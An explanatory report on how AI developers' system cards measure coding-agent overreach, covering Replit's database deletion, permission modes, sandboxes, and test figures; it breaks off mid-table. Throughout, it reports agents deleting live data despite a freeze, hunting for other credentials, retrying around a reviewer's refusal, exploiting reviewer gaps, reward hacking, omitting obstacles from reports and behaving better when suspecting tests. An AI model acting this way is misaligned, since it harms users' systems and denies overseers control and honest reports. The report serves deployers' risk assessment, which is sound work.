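# Do system card warnings about AI agent overreach give usable rates or only examples?

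## What is agent overreach, and what would a deployer need to know about it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and query databases as well as answer in text. Agent overreach is any action by an agent that goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed, whether or not it does damage. Since 2025, model developers have warned of overreach in their system cards, which they publish with each major model to describe its tests, known failures and safeguards. These warnings matter most to deployers, the people and organisations that run agents on real systems and set their permissions. Deployers need to know how often overreach happens, in which tasks and under which settings.

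In a well-documented case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran commands that wiped the live database. Fortune reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then produced a message that the database could not be restored to an earlier version, but the restoration worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

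The victim's own account, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, adds that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no setting that enforced a freeze, so the warnings were only text in a conversation. Lemkin's side had also not realised that the development version of the app shared a database with the live one. Within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes to the software around the model, but not to the model itself: separate databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, the agent's sessions connect to the development database.

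### Who writes a system card, and when

A model's developer writes its system card and normally publishes it at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, appeared on July 9, and OpenAI added more test results in August. The card covers biological and cyber risks, attempts to trick the model, health advice and factual errors. A small part covers the model's conduct as a coding agent. Anthropic (2026) condenses its cards into short summaries of capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards.

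The practice now has some legal backing. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report before or at deployment, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, says in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that a system card can serve as this report.

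A model's developer writes the system card before most customers have used the model, so the card's figures have to come from tests, simulations and in-house use. The card also describes the model rather than the product a deployer runs, which another company may have built.

### A coding session, step by step

Suppose a programmer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the folder of a web shop and types, "The checkout tests have failed since yesterday. Fix them." Claude Code is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. It sends the model the request, a list of available tools and a system prompt (a set of standing instructions). The model responds with a tool call, such as a request to read the test file. The scaffold carries out the call and returns the result, and the model issues its next call. After twenty rounds of this, the model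 has corrected a file, but the tests still fail because the test database holds stale records. The model then issues a command that empties and rebuilds the database. The full record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results is the trajectory.

What happens to that command depends first on the permission mode, which sets what an agent may do without asking a person. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops and shows the programmer the command. In acceptEdits mode, it edits files without asking and also runs a few common file commands inside the project folder, including the one that deletes files, but the database command would still bring up a prompt. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the command and blocks it if it goes beyond the request. In bypassPermissions mode, the command runs without a prompt.

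It also depends on the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the sandbox sets the technical boundary, and a separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three settings: read-only, edits within the project folder, and full access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the middle setting is the default for local work and leaves network access off. If the web shop's configuration pointed by mistake at the live database on a remote server, the command would fail under that setting unless somebody approved an exception, but with full access and no approvals it would run and the shop would lose its orders.

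### Four kinds of overreach

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One involves a destructive action, meaning an action that deletes, overwrites or disables something and is hard or impossible to undo. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

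A second kind of overreach is using unauthorised credentials. In one case, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, any of which might have belonged to a different job. A third kind is working around a restriction. When a command to release software failed an automatic check, an agent ran it again with a flag that skips the check.

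The mildest kind is unrequested extra work, such as rewriting configuration the user never mentioned. It is also the hardest to define, because a programmer who asks for a bug fix may welcome an extra test but be annoyed by a reorganised folder. The kinds can overlap, as when an agent finds a token and uses it to delete a server.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal definition that covers all four. An action is overeager if the user's prompt does not authorise it, either explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes the state of the system (files, processes, network connections, code history) or reads from a listed sensitive place, such as the folder that holds login keys. An intention that the agent never carries out does not count, and neither does reading an ordinary file.

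The definition is difficult to apply mainly because of the word "implicitly". Test designers can write down A beforehand, but nobody does this in real work. The definition also doesn't account for severity, so adding a stray setting and destroying the only copy of a company's passwords each count as one overeager action. Qu and colleagues therefore count critical cases separately.

### Oversteps and slips

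An agent can also do unauthorised damage by accident. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal but does something on its own initiative that the user would not have approved. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a private test copy.

The simplest mistake is a wrong path in a delete command. Agents often write these commands with a variable in place of the folder's name. If the variable is empty, a command meant to clear one temporary folder can target a much larger part of the disk. The user authorised a deletion, and the agent chose the right kind of action but the wrong target. Claude Code's auto mode now blocks forced deletions of whole folders when the classifier cannot determine the variable's value, and allows the command once the agent has written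 out the literal path.

Slips and oversteps need different remedies. A clearer instruction or an approval prompt may stop an overstep. Instructions do little against a slip because the agent is already trying to follow them, so a sandbox, a path check or a backup helps more. The distinction also matters for counting. A benchmark that checks only what happened to the files will count slips and oversteps together. A monitor that looks for signs of trouble in the model's written reasoning could miss a slip altogether, because the reasoning will contain nothing suspicious if the model took the wrong path to be correct.

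Some real incidents are hard to classify. The Replit agent deleted a database despite an explicit freeze, which makes the deletion an overstep. But it was working in a development session that happened to use the live database, and that part looks like a slip. The agent mentioned panic in its messages, but they deserve little weight as an explanation because the same system wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable.

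### What a deployer decides

A deployer chooses the model, the permission mode, which actions need approval, which backups to keep and how much supervision to provide. OpenAI uses Codex internally, and *Running Codex safely* describes one set of choices. Staff must work inside the sandbox, connections to expected destinations are allowed while connections to unfamiliar ones need approval, and an automatic reviewer handles routine approvals.

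Customers choose very different permission modes. In August 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan. An overreach rate measured under one of these modes could be badly wrong for a deployer who uses another.

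Approval prompts protect less than they appear to. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt was swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so an owner guarding a live database would probably do better. These caveats less easily explain why the refusal rate fell within sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

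An instruction in the chat is not as binding as a setting. Claude Code's classifier treats "don't push" as a reason to block, but it rereads the conversation at each check, and the instruction can be lost when the scaffold condenses a long conversation. Anthropic advises using a deny rule for any restriction that must hold. Codex always asks before making a call that a connected app has labelled destructive, so the deployer depends on whoever wrote the label to have labelled the call correctly.

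A deployer can make some of these decisions without statistics. Backups are cheap, and separate databases for development and live use would have been worth having at Replit however unlikely a deletion was. Rates become important when a precaution keeps taking up engineers' time, delays work for each approval, or means staying with an older model that can do less. OpenAI advises users to supervise GPT-5.6 in coding work, particularly over long trajectories, but a deployer needs rates to decide how closely to supervise it and for which tasks.

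### When a warning is actionable

A warning is actionable if it gives a deployer six things:

1. the behaviour and its severity;
2. the count and the denominator, meaning what the rate is counted over, such as test scenarios, turns, sessions or users;
3. the task conditions;
4. the scaffold and the system prompt;
5. the permission mode and other safeguards in force;
6. the uncertainty, and a comparison with the model it replaces.

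Deployers need to know how severe the harm could be to choose the right precaution, since a backup can restore a deleted file but can't undo a password leak. They also need to know which sessions a reported rate covers. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't mean that one in sixteen of all manually approved sessions ends in something like lost production data.

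A deployer would also need to know which scaffold was used, because it can greatly affect the rate of overreach. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 through 500 harmless-looking tasks and found overeager actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold that tends to stop and ask. Wording also affected the rate. In a pilot of 76 scenarios with another model, GLM-4.6, removing a paragraph that spelled out the permitted scope raised the rate from 0% to 17.1%, but the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points in the full set, where many other features of the tasks also varied.

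A deployer needs to know the task conditions as well as the scaffold, because OpenHands can look like the safest choice in one study and the most dangerous in another. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four scaffolds with five models and attributed 56% of the variation in rates to the scaffold and 21% to the model. Its highest rate, 57.2%, came from OpenHands with GLM-5, which the earlier study had not used, though the two studies shared some models. *SNARE*'s scoring also counted files that the agent added or removed unasked, and its method steered runs towards the scenarios most likely to provoke overreach. Because of that steering, the overall rate of 19.51% across 10,000 runs does not estimate how often ordinary work goes wrong.

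The 76-scenario pilot gave rates of 6.6% and 21.1% for the same model in the same scaffold when only the random seed changed, so a new model could seem three times worse than its predecessor by chance alone. Deployers still need the comparison, because those already running the older model mostly want to know whether to switch. The comparison also has to include a count. OpenAI says that absolute rates "remain low" for GPT-5.6, which leaves readers to guess the number.

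An invented warning that passes might read:

> In 12 of 20,000 replayed coding sessions (0.06%; 95% interval 0.03% to 0.10%), Model B permanently deleted data that the user had not asked it to touch. Model A, replayed on the same 20,000 sessions, did so in 5 (0.03%; 95% interval 0.01% to 0.06%). The sessions were maintenance jobs by professional programmers, typically 40 tool calls long, with live cloud credentials available. Model B ran in version 3 of our command-line tool with the standard system prompt. File edits needed no approval, a classifier reviewed other commands, and there was no sandbox.

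The intervals overlap, so the apparent doubling may be noise. No developer can test every scaffold and mode, but deployers can use this warning because it describes one configuration precisely enough for them to judge how much their own differs. Someone who runs the same tool with a sandbox has reason to expect fewer losses, and someone who has switched off the classifier should expect more.

An invented warning that fails:

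> Model B sometimes goes beyond the user's request and may delete files. This is rare, though more frequent than with Model A. We recommend supervising long sessions.

A system card warning that calls overreach "rare" could be entirely true, and it might well prompt someone to check their backups. But "rare" could mean one session in fifty or one in fifty thousand, and a team deciding whether to let the agent run overnight would need to know which.

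## Which rates has OpenAI published, and how were they measured?

In July 2026, OpenAI published two sets of test scores and one estimate from replayed coding sessions, all relevant to overreach by GPT-5.6. In September, it published a fuller version of that estimate for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, along with several new tests. The table shows how each figure scores on the six things that make a warning actionable.

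| Figure | Behaviour and severity | Count and denominator | Task conditions | Scaffold and prompt | Permission mode and safeguards | Uncertainty and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive-actions test (July) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Confirmation scores (July) | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Replayed coding sessions (July) | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
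| Replayed coding sessions (September) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Tests of obeying restrictions (September) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Workplace computer-use test (September) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

"Partly" in the last column means OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor but gave no margin of error. Only the figures from replayed sessions are based on real work, and OpenAI left out the permission mode in both months.

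### Overwriting a user's changes

Programmers often keep editing files while an agent works in the same folder. If the agent restores one of those files to its last saved version, it erases the programmer's edits. OpenAI's destructive-actions evaluation tests for this kind of loss. Testers put user changes and data in the workspace, in places chosen to induce mistakes, then give the model a task that it must finish without overwriting them.

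The evaluation's avoidance score is the share of test tasks in which the model does not destroy data it should have left alone. Its combined score is the share in which the model also completes the task correctly. Of the three GPT-5.6 versions, Sol is the flagship, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. The last three rows of this table come from a separate test of whether the model asks for confirmation.

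| Score (higher is better) | Sol | Terra | Luna | Older model (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Avoidance and correct result | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Confirmation: financial transactions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confirmation: high-stakes communication | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Confirmation: general | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Sol destroyed planted data in 17% of tasks, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as "slightly below" its predecessor's, which is fair for a five-point gap, but Sol also failed about 40% more often. Luna destroyed planted data in 27% of tasks, so a deployer who picks it to save money takes on a noticeably higher risk of data loss.

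An agent that touched nothing would get a perfect avoidance score, so the combined score also requires a correct result. Sol and GPT-5.5 tied on the combined score, each completing the task correctly and preserving the user's work in 44% of tasks. More of GPT-5.5's avoidance score came from tasks it failed. It preserved the user's work without getting a correct result in another 44% of tasks, compared with 39% for Sol.

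The testers chose both the tasks and the obstacles to be hard, so a failure rate of 17% doesn't mean that one ordinary session in six ends in lost edits. OpenAI doesn't distinguish losing one line from losing a whole project, or give the number of tasks. If there were 100 tasks per model, a five-point gap between models could easily be due to chance. A gap that size would need roughly 380 tasks per model to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, assuming the runs were independent.

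The score is hard to compare across system cards because the test conditions changed. For earlier cards, OpenAI tested and released its models with extra prompting designed to keep them from overwriting things. It trained GPT-5.6 to manage without this prompting while working more autonomously. OpenAI doesn't state whether GPT-5.5 still had the extra prompting in the July comparison. If it did, some of the five-point gap may come from the prompting rather than the model. Deployers can write their own cautious prompt, but OpenAI has published no score for GPT-5.6 with one, so they have to guess how much it would help.

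### Asking before acting

The confirmation scores come from computer use, where the model operates applications by clicking and typing. A confirmation policy lists the actions that the model must get the user's approval for before taking them. OpenAI puts this policy in the system message in ChatGPT and the API (the interface developers use to build on the model), and developers can supply their own version.

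The scores are high and have hardly moved. On general confirmations, GPT-5.2 Thinking already scored 0.94 and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.91. Sol's 0.98 for financial transactions presumably means that it asked for confirmation in 98% of the cases where the policy required it, but the card contains no definition of the score, no number of cases and no description of what "general" covers. A model could also score well by asking constantly, though in another test in the same card OpenAI counts needless requests for permission as a way of avoiding the task.

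A deployer can infer from these scores that the model usually follows a confirmation policy it is given. The scores are less useful for coding agents, which work mostly through commands rather than the screen, and whose permission mode normally determines when they ask for confirmation.

### Replaying real coding sessions

To measure how often an agent oversteps in normal work, a developer needs records of that work. But logs of actual use are a poor way to compare two models, because people give a new model different tasks from the ones they gave the old one. Deployment simulation avoids this problem by replaying recorded sessions with the new model. OpenAI piloted the method on chat in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the new model rewrote the last reply in past conversations.

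Coding sessions are harder to replay, because an agent's commands change files and servers, and the originals have since moved on. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used this procedure:

1. It took recorded coding sessions by its own staff, some with GPT-5.5 and some with a pre-final version of Sol, and cut each one off before a turn by the agent. Everything before the cut, called the prefix, stays fixed.
2. GPT-5.5 and Sol each continued from the same prefix. This step is the resampling.
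3. The new commands did not touch the real systems. Another model, the tool simulator, supplied the results. It had the codebase as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, read-only connections to other services, and the original trajectory.
4. A monitor, which is also a model, judged the new turn largely by the written reasoning. It assigned a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4.
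5. OpenAI compared how often each model reached a given severity.

Most of the misbehaviour is mild, such as overstating confidence or claiming success too early. OpenAI assigns severity level 3 to misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting cloud data without approval, disabling monitoring systems and uploading credentials to unapproved services. A deployer worried mainly about data loss can't work out its rate from the total.

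Level 4 applies only when the monitor judges the behaviour to be part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not seen Sol reach it. Because this level depends on what the model was trying to do rather than how much damage it did, an agent that carelessly wiped a company's only database would still be at level 3.

### The July estimate

The GPT-5.6 card shows the level 3 rates as bars in a chart, and its text reports only that Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, read Sol's bar as 0.00251, or about one replayed turn in 400.

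OpenAI sums this up with the phrase "absolute rates remain low". Elsewhere in the same card it is more exact, forecasting, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 ChatGPT turns with Sol will break its harassment policy. Transformer puts serious misbehaviour in coding at 251 on the same scale. The two figures cover different products and different kinds of harm, but OpenAI could have stated the second as plainly as the first. According to thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, Micah Carroll of OpenAI called the coding result concerning.

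The rate is also per turn rather than per working session, because the monitor graded one turn per prefix. A session can contain many turns.

OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts (settings that let the model think longer), which its staff use widely. It also saw stronger effects when the system prompt urged the model to keep going. Deployers control both the effort setting and the prompt, so lowering the effort or removing such instructions seems a sensible precaution. However, the system card doesn't break down rates by effort or prompt, so it's unclear how much either change would help.

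OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mostly to the model's eagerness to finish the task and to its permissive reading of instructions, which treats anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. If that is right, a request that states what is off limits should prevent more of this misbehaviour than one that leaves the limits to common sense.

OpenAI warns against reading the estimate as a forecast for customers, because internal and external use differ. It calls the results "an additional signal about internal deployment risk", not "a direct measure of external deployment safety". OpenAI's staff run long research jobs on the company's own systems, so a small firm that maintains a web shop could see a higher or lower rate. The caution is reasonable, but it leaves customers without an estimate for their own use.

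### How far to trust the simulation

To check realism, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol itself as a judge, showing it pairs of trajectories, one real and one resampled, and asking which was real. It picked the resampled trajectory 42% of the time. If the simulation were perfect, the judge could only guess and would do so 50% of the time, so the result suggests that the resampled trajectories are good but detectable. However, a poor judge would also produce a figure near 50%, and a convincing trajectory doesn't guarantee that the rate of misbehaviour is right.

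OpenAI ran a better check on its ChatGPT simulations. It replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the simulated rates with the actual ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for content that breaks OpenAI's policies. For misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT it was 1.5, and several of the errors were too large to be explained by noise. The card has no such figure for coding. If the factor were also 1.5 there, a simulated rate of 0.25% could correspond to an actual rate of about 0.17% to 0.38% in OpenAI's internal use. The error could well be larger, since simulating a server's responses is harder than replaying a chat.

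OpenAI also could not check its older ChatGPT forecasts against what followed, because it had changed its simulation too much since the GPT-5.5 card for a fair comparison. It does have some support for its coding figures, since it saw increases of similar size over GPT-5.5 when it monitored staff using Sol.

The monitor is another source of error. OpenAI cautions that automatic labels in its chat simulations may be imprecise for rare behaviours, and severity level 3 is rare. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 1,000 would alone account for 0.1 percentage points, or two-fifths of Sol's bar. Such errors matter less for the comparison between models if the monitor makes them about equally often for both, so the direction of the July result is more reliable than its size.

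### GPT-6 Astra and the first published counts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) repeats this measurement and states the numbers. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a new final turn for the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks, running in the production version of Codex with their usual system prompts. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at severity 3 or above.

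If the flags are independent events, the 95% intervals calculated from the counts are roughly 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol. These intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, they don't account for mistakes by the monitor or the simulator. The realism score was 42.6%, almost the same as in July.

OpenAI used only tasks that had at least one tool call and whose conversation and files it could recover, which may have left out some of the messier sessions. It doesn't state which sandbox or approval settings applied. Its published rules require staff to work inside the sandbox, but a customer can't tell whether a sandbox would have stopped a flagged action.

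Sol's September rate, about one turn in 740, is also only about half the July rate of about one in 400 that Transformer read from the chart. The monitor covered 11 categories of misbehaviour in September and only 6 in July, which should have raised the count, if anything. The July prefixes came partly from sessions with a pre-final version of Sol, and the two sets of tasks may have differed in other ways. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap. It used much the same method both times, so anyone who plans around either figure should allow for at least this much variation.

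When OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6 Sol, it ran another comparison on 50,319 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had 66 flags (0.131%), close to its earlier September result, and GPT-6 Sol had 42 (0.083%). Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 3% of the time, so the evidence for a lower rate is weaker for GPT-6 Sol than for Astra.

The overall totals don't show that some types of flag increased. Flags at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.62% for Astra, but Astra received more flags for searching for credentials. GPT-6 Sol received more flags for exfiltration (sending data where it should not go). The card's text gives no rates for either category. For a deployer whose agents work near production passwords, a rise in credential searching could matter more than the fall in the total.

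A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated trajectories, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI therefore recalculated the result using only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol. This accounts for suspicion in the written reasoning, but a model might suspect a test without writing it down.

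### Pressing against a barrier

Serious overreach is so rare in replayed work that 54,000 tasks yield only a few dozen cases. OpenAI's other September tests provoke it by putting an obstacle between the model and its goal. All of these tests ran without the wider set of safeguards that customers normally have.

One test begins just after Auto-review, the automatic reviewer in Codex, has refused a command. The refusal message includes an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps that the testers had left in the reviewer's configuration. Astra did neither. In a slightly revised version of the test, Sol's rate was 7.3%.

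A companion test uses obstacles in the environment, such as an "access denied" error, in mostly low-stakes situations. OpenAI counts it as a failure if the model looks for another way to reach the same goal. Sol failed in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Many programmers would want an agent to look for another route after a routine error, so they might not mind some of these failures. Even so, the rates show that an error message alone is a weak barrier, so a deployer who wants to keep an agent out of a system should remove its access.

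OpenAI built the third test after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident centred on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to break into a specified target. For the test, OpenAI chose the hardest of these problems and planted a honeypot, a second and easier target, in the surrounding infrastructure. A model that goes after the honeypot has exceeded its authorised scope. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports rates of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0% for Astra.

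Sol's figure is 48.2% in the launch post's results, 55.4% in the main part of the system card and 59.6% in an appendix that used a revised version of the test. All three support the same conclusion about Sol, but they differ by up to 11.4 percentage points under the same test name. They also describe a model attacking nearly impossible hacking problems with its safeguards off, so we can infer very little from them about how it would handle a request to fix a checkout page.

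Astra's zero also needs care, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs in the text. Even no failures in 300 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of 1%. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Not every model in the family is at zero. GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, stayed within bounds on the honeypot test 99.93% of the time, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*

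### Computer use with and without safeguards

OpenAI's most useful table for choosing settings comes from a test in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging, project management and sales tools. The tasks have ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each can be done safely. OpenAI ran them with and without the confirmation policy that its users get by default. These are some of the results:

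| Misaligned outcome (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Weakening security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

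The confirmation policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half and its destructive actions to zero. It made much less difference to Astra, which had less room to improve, and data exfiltration did not fall. The policy is therefore well worth keeping for a deployer who has to stay on the older model.

The card does not give the number of tasks behind the rate for each type of harm. Sol's 38.0% for unauthorised transactions is higher than its overall rate, so it can't be a share of all the tasks. Each row presumably counts only tasks in which that harm was possible.

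Sol's July confirmation score for financial transactions was 0.98, which suggests a failure rate of about 2%. On the September tasks in the table, with a confirmation policy in place, it made unauthorised transactions 7.4% of the time. Both results can be correct, because the September tasks were deliberately confusing and the July score may have covered only cases in which Sol clearly needed to ask. A deployer who had seen only the July score would probably have trusted Sol too much with a company card.

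OpenAI's launch post features a related benchmark on which Sol had misaligned outcomes in 22.0% of tasks and Astra in 2.4%. OpenAI chose tasks to elicit misbehaviour and ran the models in a simple research scaffold without Auto-review or a confirmation policy, a configuration it says Codex users never encounter. With Auto-review on, the rates were 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra. Switching from Sol to Astra therefore cuts the rate about ninefold for a deployer with no safeguards, but only by a factor of 2.4 for one already using Auto-review. Keeping Sol and turning on Auto-review achieves most of the reduction that switching to Astra without safeguards does.

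OpenAI also ran three Anthropic models through the benchmark, without Auto-review. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5%, Claude Opus 5 scored 11.5% and Claude Fable 5 scored 18.3%. Such comparisons are rare and useful, but OpenAI chose the tasks, and it notes that the companies' built-in safeguards and computer tools differ.

### Longer jobs and newer models

In the July card, OpenAI urged users to supervise GPT-5.6 over long trajectories but gave no figure for how risk grows with length. The closest figures are in an appendix about dots that OpenAI added to the Astra card on September 29. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computers. In one test, a dot worked through a chain of related tasks whose permitted scope often changed without the user saying so. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of samples contained a moderate overstep, such as an edit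 to a shared document or information carried over from an unrelated task. With ten tasks in between, 19.7% did. None of the oversteps was severe.

Time by itself seemed to matter less. When OpenAI varied Astra's simulated time budget from four minutes to a year, it persisted after a warning in 15% to 17% of runs. Together these results suggest that starting a fresh session for each new job would help more than a time limit, at least with Astra. Clear instructions also seem to work. In a test that changed the conditions partway through a task, dots passed all 17 cases in which the user's permissions explicitly changed, although 17 cases are too few to rule out a failure rate of 10% or more.

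OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The next release in the Astra line was therefore GPT-6.2, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. According to a summary from the card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of their reports to users. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was in a test. The omissions matter to a deployer who relies on the agent's own account of a job, since an agent that leaves out an obstacle may also leave out how it got past it.

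OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. At least for warnings, then, the test overstated these models' failures, even though growing awareness of tests would seem to make all these figures too optimistic. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. On this evidence, a deployer can use the test to choose between two models, but can't assume its failure rate will match the one in their own logs.

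## Which rates has Anthropic published, and how were they measured?

Anthropic first published dedicated tests of overreach in February 2026, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and added two tests of destructive actions in April. All of these tests put the model in situations that invite overreach, whereas OpenAI's deployment simulation starts from ordinary sessions. Anthropic's rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a deployer will lose data. The table lists the main figures with their dates and scores them on the six parts of an actionable warning.

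| Figure | Published | Behaviour and severity | Count and denominator | Task conditions | Scaffold and prompt | Permission mode and safeguards | Uncertainty and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | February 2026, repeated in April | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Over-eager computer use | February 2026, revised in April | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
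| Destructive production evaluation | April 7, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Claude Code resampling test | April 7, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Internal monitoring | April 7, 2026, and later | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Weakened-sandbox test | November 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

In the count column, "Partly" means Anthropic gives a percentage, or an upper limit on one, but not the number of runs it is based on. The scores in the last row are for the November figures as the news site Help Net Security reported them.

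Permission mode is the weakest column, which is surprising because Anthropic makes Claude Code and every Claude Code session runs in some mode. Anthropic can break results down by mode, because it separated manual approval from auto mode in the figures on flagged sessions that it published outside the system cards.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

In its 2025 system cards, including the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic mostly measured a related problem, reward hacking, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. A model reward-hacks when it technically completes a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose, such as writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. The user gets bad code, but the model hasn't necessarily touched anything it should have left alone.

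In one of these tests, Anthropic gives the model coding problems that have no solution. The model can keep trying until it either gives up or cheats. Anthropic runs the test once with minimal instructions and once with a prompt that asks the model to report a faulty task rather than cheat. These results come from the Opus 4.6 card and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Cheating on impossible tasks (lower is better) | Minimal instructions | Told not to cheat |
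|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |
| Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 28% |

Every model cheated less with the instruction, but all five still cheated in at least a fifth of the tasks. Anthropic calls Opus 4.6 a "modest improvement" on Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't state the number of tasks, but every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5% after allowing for rounding, which fits 40 tasks. With 40 tasks, the fall from 55% to 50% would be a difference of two tasks, and even the fall from 35% to 23% could be due to chance.

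Anthropic repeated the test for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills. *Section 4a*, a page from an unofficial wiki about that card, lists the new chart's values for Opus 4.6 as 45.0% and, with the instruction, 37.5%. The same model's cheating rate with the instruction was therefore 23% of tasks in February and 37.5% in April. The scaffold may have changed between the two runs, or the difference may be noise. Either way, a gap of about ten points on this test is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

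### Workarounds in computer use

Section 6.2.3 of the Opus 4.6 card also covers overreach, which Anthropic calls overly agentic behaviour. Anthropic wrote new tests for it after early reports from people using the model. In one case, Opus 4.6 had finished a job on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with an access token it had identified as someone else's.

The section's claims about Opus 4.6 rest on different kinds of evidence:

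| Claim about Opus 4.6, compared with Opus 4.5 | Evidence |
|---|---|
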